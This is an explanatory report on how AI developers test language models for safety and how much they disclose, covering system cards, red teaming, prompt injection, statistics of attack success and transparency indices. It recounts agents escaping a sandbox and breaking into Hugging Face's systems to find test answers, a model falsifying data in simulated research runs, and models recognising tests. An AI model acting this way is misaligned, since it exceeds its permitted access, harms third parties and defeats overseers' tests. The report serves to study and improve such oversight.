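# Transparency in LLM safety testing and public research into model security

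## What is safety testing of language models, and who sees the results?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train them further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs, then sell access to them through products such as ChatGPT.

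Safety testing is meant to find out what harm a model could do and whether the measures against that harm work. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the models, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard noted in November 2026. Each company decides how much of the results to publish, within the limits of a few laws. The basic unit of testing is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In earlier evaluations, as OpenAI describes them, a tester asked a question, the model answered and somebody marked the answer. Current models also work as agents, using tools and pursuing a task through many steps with little supervision. Testing an agent can take many hours, and developers try to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with restricted access to the outside world.

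### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from causing harm, so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model, escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know where it came from. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, counted more than 17,000 recorded events, and wrote that it did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned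 about its own data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI began an investigation, found the connection on 20 July, and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. Its first notice described the research model as a "pre-release model", and a week later the company added that it had never meant to release it.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which disclosed that an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. An alert on 27 June led to an inquiry, after which on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. An outage on 4 July then exposed a serious compromise of an internal server, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July after repairs. The leaders who handled that outage did not know about the agents' message exchange or its significance.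 Outsiders had no chance of learning about it either, because a company publishes a system card, its report on a model's abilities, risks and tests, when it releases a model, and OpenAI had no plan to release this one. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside analysis, also on 26 August. OpenAI had asked them to limit it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

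### The basic terms

An evaluation can be simple. Before OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, testers gave it a task that would normally require a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the model's final message did not acknowledge the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol left out this acknowledgement about ten times as often as Astra. Choosing what to count is harder than it looks. Business Standard describes an example from a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November, in which a model that refuses every question about suicide scores well if testers count refusals, even though a person in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help.

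An invented example illustrates the other terms. A school gives its pupils a tutoring assistant that should explain things but never write a finished essay. Its safeguards might be training that makes the model decline such requests and a filter that checks each answer before the pupil sees it. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Here, two teachers spend an afternoon trying to make the assistant write an essay. A message that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

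In a prompt injection attack, the malicious instructions come from material the assistant reads, rather than from its user. For example, a pupil might ask an assistant to summarise a web page whose author has hidden a line telling any AI system to recommend a certain brand of pencil. If the assistant obeys, the pupil may never notice. The same kind of attack could do more harm when an agent that reads web pages also has access to somebody's email or bank account.

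Results on prompt injection also depend heavily on how testers count successful attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged over single encounters. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such testing, used a set of 1,810 attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results for Astra do not contradict each other, because both the attacks and the calculations differed, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would get a more favourable impression of the model's security.

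### One model from training to release

Astra is a good example of the stages of testing because OpenAI has described them in some detail. While a model is in training, its developer saves versions of it, called checkpoints, and evaluates them. Company staff and the company's own monitoring programs do the testing at this stage, and the results go to researchers, managers and internal safety committees. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which abilities call for which protections. OpenAI announced this in August and promised to work with governments and safety institutes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post of 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and had held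 back a large training run until 28 August. This was unusually early news about a model still in development, though it consisted of the company's conclusions.

Next comes internal use, when employees begin to work with the model, often as a coding agent. Under rules that OpenAI introduced that summer, Astra first had to pass an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this check as "blocking", so a model that fails it does not go into internal use. Astra then went through a period of restricted use, with monitoring that can call in a human to stop the work. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have continued 54,218 past employee tasks. Its automated monitor flagged 34 cases of behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed, ran and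 graded this test, and the public saw the results on 3 September, the day of release.

Some evaluators think outsiders should be involved at these earlier stages. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." The Hugging Face incident supports his view, because the model that did most of the damage had no release date for outside testers to work towards.

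The outside tests in OpenAI's system card for Astra examined the model at or near its final form. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Apollo Research, Gray Swan and the security firm Irregular took part. They had little time. Apollo had three days, two of them with high-volume access to a checkpoint whose written reasoning it could read. UK AISI studied how easily a monitor could catch Astra misbehaving, but could not complete the part that tested Astra as an agent.

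Each tester knows its own results in full, OpenAI receives findings from all of them, and the public gets summaries in the system card. OpenAI supports testers who want to publish more, after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. According to the system card, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one of the tests that the firm Irregular ran of attacks on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its own report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

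OpenAI published the system card with the release on 3 September. The card is long, but OpenAI describes its section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that might help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group and the leaders who approved the release used the fuller internal report.

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it, but normally only by sending it requests with the safeguards switched on. The company can also revise the results it has published. In September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding a faulty set-up, and added a fuller statement of what its alignment tests could not establish. The numbers in the card therefore changed within a month of its publication.

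### Transparency, access and assurance

Calls for more openness about testing often combine demands that a company could meet separately. One is transparency, which means publishing information, for example in a system card. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now publish a system card or something similar. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines which parts of their testing methods developers included in three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, and which they left out. But readers still have to take even a complete report on trust. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the simulation on 54,218 employee tasks from a description of it.

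Access means letting outsiders run their own tests. Companies hesitate to grant much of it because each additional person who can see the inner workings of a secret system could leak them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) raises a less familiar concern, that if the company can watch everything an evaluator does, outsiders have less reason to trust the evaluator's independence or results. Access also does not guarantee transparency, since a tester bound by a confidentiality agreement may learn a great deal that the public never hears.

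Assurance is the most demanding of these because an outsider has to vouch for a claim. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, expects outside assessments to help confirm what companies claim about dangerous abilities and protections. The UK AI Security Institute is more cautious, writing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that independent tests can check a company's claims but that the science is too young for them to certify that a system is safe. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reported questions about the evaluators' independence.

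Giving outside testers access to a model and publishing their findings does not always establish whether the model is safe. Apollo tested Astra, and OpenAI published its conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had little time for testing, and at the highest reasoning setting about half of Astra's samples contained signs that the model recognised the situation as a test. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently elsewhere.

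### Safety and security

Safety covers any harm that a model might cause, including unintended harm, such as when a chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice. Model security is narrower and concerns how well a model and its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to misuse, manipulate or steal the model. Theft is included because a thief could run a copy of the model without the company's filters and monitoring. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints.

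A jailbreak belongs to both fields, since an attacker defeats a measure that exists to prevent harm. The Hugging Face incident also belongs to both. No outside attacker had manipulated the agents, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to leave the sandbox, but the victim still faced stolen credentials and intruders in its servers, as it would have after a criminal attack. OpenAI's technical report draws separate lessons for security and alignment. *Path to Astra* names two routes to severe cyber harm that OpenAI's protections must cover: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions on its own. Testing for one reveals little about the other, so a company could publish excellent results against jailbreaks even if its agents could escape a sandbox without any user tampering with them.

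The two aims can also conflict. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models from leading developers. The safeguards on those models blocked the work because the requests contained real attack code and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models and was passing the experience on to their providers.

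## What must a test report contain for an outsider to judge it?

Suppose the company behind a school's tutoring assistant reports only that testers tried 300 times to get a finished essay out of the assistant and never succeeded. A headteacher cannot tell from this whether the testers were any good, whether they had the version her pupils will use, or how often the assistant might still fail once thousands of pupils try.

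System cards contain many claims like this, and several groups have listed what a company should publish alongside them. The most detailed list is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed its 28 criteria in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Governments followed in July 2026 with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Canada's AI Safety Institute wrote a companion piece, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the government department ISED published. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*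 (2026) presents the network's guide as a way to make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

### The question and the model

A report should first state what the test was for. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm from its abilities. A test of one does not measure the other. ISED also wants evaluators to state the kind of use they had in mind. A test that imitates a pupil who asks once and gives up reveals little about how the model responds to a pupil who rephrases the same request a hundred times.

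The report should also state which result would have changed the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to specify what scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they committed to this before the test. Otherwise a company can decide that any score is acceptable after seeing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found this gap in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams of experts had used the model to write research plans in biology. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it. Without that number, readers can't tell how close the model is to the threshold.

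A report must also identify which version of the model was tested, because developers test many checkpoints and the one that produced a score may differ from the one on sale. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic checked that model for deliberate underperformance by sampling 1,000 test transcripts from several versions, including two partly trained ones. Because Anthropic named the versions, readers know that only some of this evidence concerns the finished model.

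A report may need to give more than the name of the checkpoint, because two honest teams could publish quite different numbers for the same attack on the same model. The International Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one of them stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran one published attack against one small Llama model and varied only technical details of this kind. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation.

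### Results with and without safeguards

The tutoring assistant might have produced no essays because its filter works, or because it writes too badly to finish one. In the second case, the company has learned nothing about the filter, and next year's better model may write essays for anyone who asks. A reader needs results with the safeguards off and with them on, called pre- and post-mitigation results, to tell these cases apart.

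Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation FAR.AI, made this case in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* with a small study of four models, all since superseded. They first measured the models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then turned the questions into requests a would-be poisoner might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other models with fewer than 15%.

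Either set of results would mislead on its own. On knowledge alone, o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, although o1 refused far more often. A reader who saw only the compliance results would rate o1 much like Gemini and miss that o1 is more knowledgeable, which matters if someone gets past its safeguards. The study's obvious weakness, which Bowen and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had to measure knowledge with questions mild enough to pass the filters, because they had no access to the models without safeguards. They also chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily, to illustrate the method.

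The report should give a third number, the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. An assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score on the 300-attempt test but be useless to the school. Beyer and colleagues found that researchers who propose new defences rarely report in full how much those defences increase refusals of harmless requests.

### The effort behind the result

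A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may only mean that the testers did not try hard to bring out what the model can do. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it includes rewording instructions, giving the model more time to reason and letting it try again. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, where the model had one attempt at each task. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

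Which of these numbers is right depends on the question. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* quotes its reason, which was that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. That rule is sensible for estimating danger, but not for deciding whether to trust the model with a tax return.

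Testers can also produce a score that is too high, by adjusting their instructions until the model does well on a set of questions and then reporting the score on those same questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It also asks testers to record the settings they tried and discarded, which would let an outsider see how thoroughly they had searched for good ones.

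When people do the testing, readers need to know how many there were and how skilled they were. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said that they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. The significance of that result depends on whether the participants were specialists or first-year students. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask how a developer recruited the people whose performance it compares with the model's. Such details are often missing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that question-and-answer benchmarks were the only biological tests in the companies' system cards whose results a reader could clearly interpret. For the other tests, the companies gave too little information for readers to tell what the results meant.

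The same applies to attacks on safeguards. If two teachers under no time pressure make three hundred attempts to get past the safeguards, the results are weak evidence of how well those safeguards would hold up against thirty pupils with an essay due the next morning.

### The arithmetic of attempts

If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is just under 1%. This is the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. To calculate it, let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that the result of one attempt does not affect the chance of another. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − *p*)^300, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the bound. A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After *n* attempts without a success, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/300,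 or 1%.

A success rate of 1% allows 10,000 successes in a million attempts, and a popular product can receive a million requests quickly. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

A low success rate per attempt also adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. A company could accurately describe this model as 99.5% resistant, and a critic could just as accurately say that attackers who try 200 times usually get through.

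OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of prompt injection attacks. At that rate, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts succeeds would be about 3%. Gray Swan estimated 8.5%. The number of attempts therefore explains only part of the gap between the two results, and the rest must have other causes, such as Gray Swan's choice of attacks.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often false. Suppose one of 200 requests always gets an essay out of the tutoring assistant and the other 199 never do. The average success rate is again 0.5%. A pupil who picks one request at random and sends it 200 times has a 0.5% chance of getting an essay, far below 63%, while a pupil who sends each request once is certain to get one. The assumption also fails when attackers learn from each refusal, which raises their chances, or when the company suspends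 accounts after a few suspicious requests, which lowers them.

Testers' own attempts can be just as dependent on one another. If they sent thirty variations on each of ten ideas, they made 300 attempts but may have learned little more than they would have from ten truly different attempts. For ten attempts, the upper bound is about 26%. A report should therefore state how many different approaches the testers used as well as the total number of attempts. The bound applies only to attempts like the ones they made, not to methods that nobody thought of.

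### Noise from small datasets

Most results fall between 0% and 100%, and the usual way to express their uncertainty is a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

Beyer and colleagues argue that small test sets are a problem throughout safety testing. Commonly used sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use fewer, sometimes as few as 40, without explaining how they chose them. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, not counting the randomness in the model's answers. Few papers report such intervals. When Beyer and colleagues re-examined key results from a well-known paper on training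 models to refuse, they found that the public datasets alone would not have been enough to establish them.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent model with downloadable weights, shows how a large test set can contain few tests of each kind. The model's developers used 100 conversations for each category of harm. Sixty of these were single requests, fifteen at each of four levels of harmfulness. Even if the model handled all fifteen correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate at that level would be 18%. An average over all categories rests on much more data, but a reader concerned with one particular danger cannot use it.

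Beyer and colleagues fairly present the case for small datasets. Strong attacks can take hundreds of thousands of computations for each request, so requiring large datasets would shut out many university researchers. Fifty examples are also enough to demonstrate an attack that nearly always works. This seems right for a researcher who wants to show that a weakness exists, but a company that claims a weakness is absent or very rare needs far more examples.

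### What single prompts miss

A test can use thousands of requests and still miss failures that appear only over the course of a conversation. In its November paper, quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warns that people obtain harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". In the paper's example, as Business Standard relates it, a user preparing a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds innocent, and only the whole conversation reveals that the user is looking for vulnerable people. Anthropic has a second model play the user and react to each answer, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

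The size of the effect is less settled. Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in the result, attacked 15 commercial models with single requests and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Depending on the model, single requests succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and conversations between 7.89% and 88.30%. The two tests ranked the models differently, so a buyer could not rely on single-request results to compare how models hold up in conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safe answers became less frequent as conversations grew longer, and its measurements suggest that more effective prompts were not the cause.

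*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight models' refusal rates on single requests and on longer agent tasks. The rates differed by only 0.063 on average, with four models refusing more often on the agent tasks and four on the single requests. A likely explanation for the contrast with Cisco's results is that the extra steps in an agent task come from the model's use of tools, whereas Cisco's attackers were responding to what the model had just said. A report should therefore state how long the conversations were and who or what the model was interacting with. The multi-turn conversations in the Beam tests averaged three turns, and many would have ended before Anthropic's fifth message.

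### How the testers counted successes

When a test produces thousands of answers, testers usually use another language model, known as a judge, to decide which ones count as failures. Anthropic notes that judges can overlook harmful content and tend to favor longer answers and answers from their own developer's models. A judge may pass an answer because it opens with a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow.

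To measure how much the choice of judge can matter, Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on 5,269,564 answers. They found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, with large differences even among four models derived from the same original. The judge alone could therefore make one company's model appear 15 points safer than another's.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make an error. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 attempts on a model that never fails is about 87%. A report that counts an attack as successful if any of many attempts succeeds can therefore exaggerate the danger, while a judge that misses harmful answers hides it. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking a small sample of answers by hand, for example 100, for each new attack or defence. They also concede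 that judges are improving and that there is no practical alternative at this scale.

Even a perfect judge cannot tell whether the model would have behaved the same way outside the test. The International Network asks evaluators to report any signs that a model recognised the evaluation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of the expected effect. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

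### Who could stop publication

Accurate reports can still mislead if someone chose which ones the public would see. Suppose that attacks on a model succeed 1% of the time, and that the company hires ten outside teams to make 100 independent attempts each. Each team has a 37% chance of seeing no successes, so about four of the ten will report none. If the company allows only those four to publish, their reports will be accurate, but readers will see 400 attempts without a success and calculate an upper bound of 0.75%, which is below the true rate.

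A reader needs to know who could delay, edit or block a report, and how many other tests took place. The published standards are weak here. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which would reveal a payment but might not reveal a power to block publication. McCaslin and colleagues ask for notable disagreements over what the results mean and for the time staff had to interpret them before release, but their checklist has no question about control over publication. This omission matters because outside evaluators work without uniform rules and, as Huo reported, from the weaker position. Each report could state in one line whether the developer's review, such as the one OpenAI carries out, led to any changes.

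### What to keep back

The four standards have different purposes, and none of them covers everything a reader would need.

| Standard | What it covers | What stays out of public view |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Companies' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | Hazardous details, which go to an independent third party |
| International Network | Automated tests, mainly of abilities, by outside evaluators | Benchmark questions or answers, where secrecy prevents contamination |
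| ISED | Evaluations of all kinds, in general terms | Dangerous test material, attack methods and a large share of test questions |
| Bowen and colleagues | Results with and without safeguards | Models without safeguards, which only government institutes would receive |

The International Network's guide explicitly leaves out red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so it would not cover the tutoring assistant's 300 attempts. McCaslin and colleagues give much more specific criteria, but they judge only how well a company reports a test, so a company could meet all the criteria with a bad test.

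The first of two main reasons for secrecy is the risk of misuse. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may need correct answers to compare with the model's, and those answers are dangerous. ISED would have evaluators describe how they created and checked such material and, where possible, publish harmless invented examples in its place. It would similarly limit the details of jailbreaking methods to the developer and trusted government bodies, and give the public a general description. Whether researchers should publish more than this is a separate dispute.

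The second reason is contamination. Once test questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they were trained on the answers. ISED thinks evaluators must hold back a large proportion of their questions, since a developer could use even a sample to generate similar ones for training. Beyer and colleagues propose that the makers of future datasets regularly release questions they had held back, perhaps every quarter.

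McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give any sensitive details they withhold to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which would add a statement to the published report so that readers don't have to rely entirely on the company. Bowen and colleagues go further and would let such institutes test the model without its safeguards, under strict security. They want companies to disclose at least whether a model exceeded a danger threshold set in advance, and encourage them to publish the raw scores too.

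Most of the basic facts should be reported despite both reasons for withholding details. The model version, the number of attempts, the judge's error rate and the confidence interval would be of little use to an attacker, and they cannot contaminate a later test.

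## How much do AI companies publish about their tests?

Most large AI companies publish something about how they test their models, but few publish enough for outsiders to check the results. Two regular studies compare the companies. Researchers from Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts the facts companies disclose about their main models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, runs the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices.

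### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about what a company has made public. A company scores one point for each yes. The questions cover topics ranging from the electricity used in training to the terms of use. Five are about a model's risks, five are about the measures taken against those risks, and three are about the arrangements for outsiders who find flaws.

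Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, and seven agreed. The researchers used public documents to write reports on six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, with help from a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could contest its scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

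*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* records an average score of 37 in the index's first edition, in October 2023. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to just under 41 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI was the median company, with a score of 35.

The score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers rewrote the test. In 2025, 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Several became stricter. For example, the researchers no longer wanted to reward vague descriptions of a model's abilities, such as "text generation", so they now ask which abilities the company specifically trained the model to have.

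The index also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies that appeared in both years, the average fell by only five to six points, about a third of the drop in the overall average. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. This probably lowered the scores, since a company that writes its own report can reveal facts it has never published.

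Some companies became less open. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it released no technical report for Llama 4, although it had released one for Llama 2. OpenAI's score fell from 49 to 35. In 2024, OpenAI pointed to a description of how its reviewers and automated systems detect misuse and suspend offenders, but Wan and colleagues found much less about this in the system card for its o3 model. The scores of IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, rose considerably.

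### What companies disclosed about safety tests

Companies publish more about what their models can do than about the harm the models might cause. Twelve of the 13 companies published ability test results when they released their models, but only four published risk test results. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model was trained on the answers.

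The table compares four companies' disclosures about their 2025 flagship models. The last column shows how many of all 13 companies met each indicator.

| What the company disclosed | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Meta (Llama 4) | Of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risks it considered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | Yes | Yes | No | No | 4 |
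| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Outsiders who evaluated the model before release | No | No | No | No | 2 |
| Outside parties under contract to evaluate risks | Yes | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| How well the safeguards work | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | No | No | No | No | 0 |
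| Measures against theft of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |

The figure of two for evaluation before release follows from Wan and colleagues' scores for the whole group of risk indicators, which leave only IBM and Writer as candidates. This is surprising, because OpenAI and Anthropic both named outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. A "no" means that a disclosure did not meet the indicator's detailed requirements, but it does not prove that no outside test took place. A company also does not get the point if it publishes its risk results some weeks after releasing a model.

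Only IBM published the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat its risk tests. For the other twelve companies, a sceptical reader could at best design a similar test and see whether the results roughly matched. Small technical differences can change such results a great deal (see the previous section), so a mismatch would not show who was wrong.

Three of the seven indicators on monitoring after release concern outside researchers. They cover bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), a procedure for disclosing flaws, and safe harbour. IBM met all seven indicators, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. At most nine companies can therefore have had a satisfactory disclosure procedure or a safe harbour policy. At most eight can have met the bug bounty indicator, because Anthropic did not disclose key terms of its programme. OpenAI described its bug bounty programme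 in detail.

A company's total score is a poor guide to how open it is about safety testing. Its score on the ten indicators for risks and measures against them is more useful. OpenAI scored 35 overall and DeepSeek 32, but OpenAI met seven of those ten indicators and DeepSeek met two. DeepSeek earned many of its points by describing its model's design and the computers it used for training.

### The AI Safety Index

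The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is more recent and grades companies on how good their practices are as well as how open they are about them. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test scores up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts on AI and its governance then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

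Grades were low in risk assessment, an area with six of the indicators. These cover tests for dangerous abilities, the effort put into those tests, controlled trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties.

| Company | Risk assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Anthropic | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ |
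| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

OpenAI ranked first in the C+ group because it tested for a wider range of risks and worked with more varied outside testers. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models could do AI research or deceive their developers. Google DeepMind's model cards, its equivalent of system cards, were less detailed. Meta had done more testing than before but left out tests of manipulation. The reviewers found little to assess for the four companies with an F.

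None of the leading companies had run a controlled trial with human participants for the flagship models in the index, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, which the institute regards as a limit on the testers' independence. Other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. Payment alone does not show that a tester was biased, since someone has to fund the work, but readers can't judge how much the money mattered without knowing the terms.

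The survey was meant to fill such gaps. It had 35 questions, six on outside testing before release. This year the institute asked companies to describe their financial and commercial ties to each evaluator, and to say whether either had a role in governing the other. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not; it was the first time xAI had not replied since the index began. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its own staff's use of a model, answering that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

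These grades are expert opinions. Panel members could decide for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the Future of Life Institute does not publish how each member voted. Some members are outspoken critics of the industry. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results. The risk assessment grades are more useful here than the overall grades, which also reflect matters such as military contracts and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

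System cards published after the index still have gaps on some of the same points. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra omits the fuller account of the safeguards, which is in an internal report. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 does not include the score in its biology exercise that would have been needed to change the company's decision. Both cards contain far more than the reviewers found for the lowest-ranked companies, but readers would struggle to compare the two models from them because the companies chose different tests and reported them differently.

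### What a high score can and cannot show

Neither index checks whether companies' statements are true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that does little testing from one that tests thoroughly but doesn't disclose it. The Transparency Index avoids this problem by scoring only disclosure, so a good score may have little to do with the quality of the tests.

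Wan and colleagues, for example, quote seven risk scores from IBM's report, between 0.81 and 0.87, for matters such as violence, deception and leaks of personal information. The list has no confidence intervals and is headed Granite 3.0, although the flagship model in the index was Granite 3.3. IBM was still unusually open, and its published code would let others investigate further. But a business can't tell from a score of 0.87 for deception whether the model is safe enough to advise its customers.

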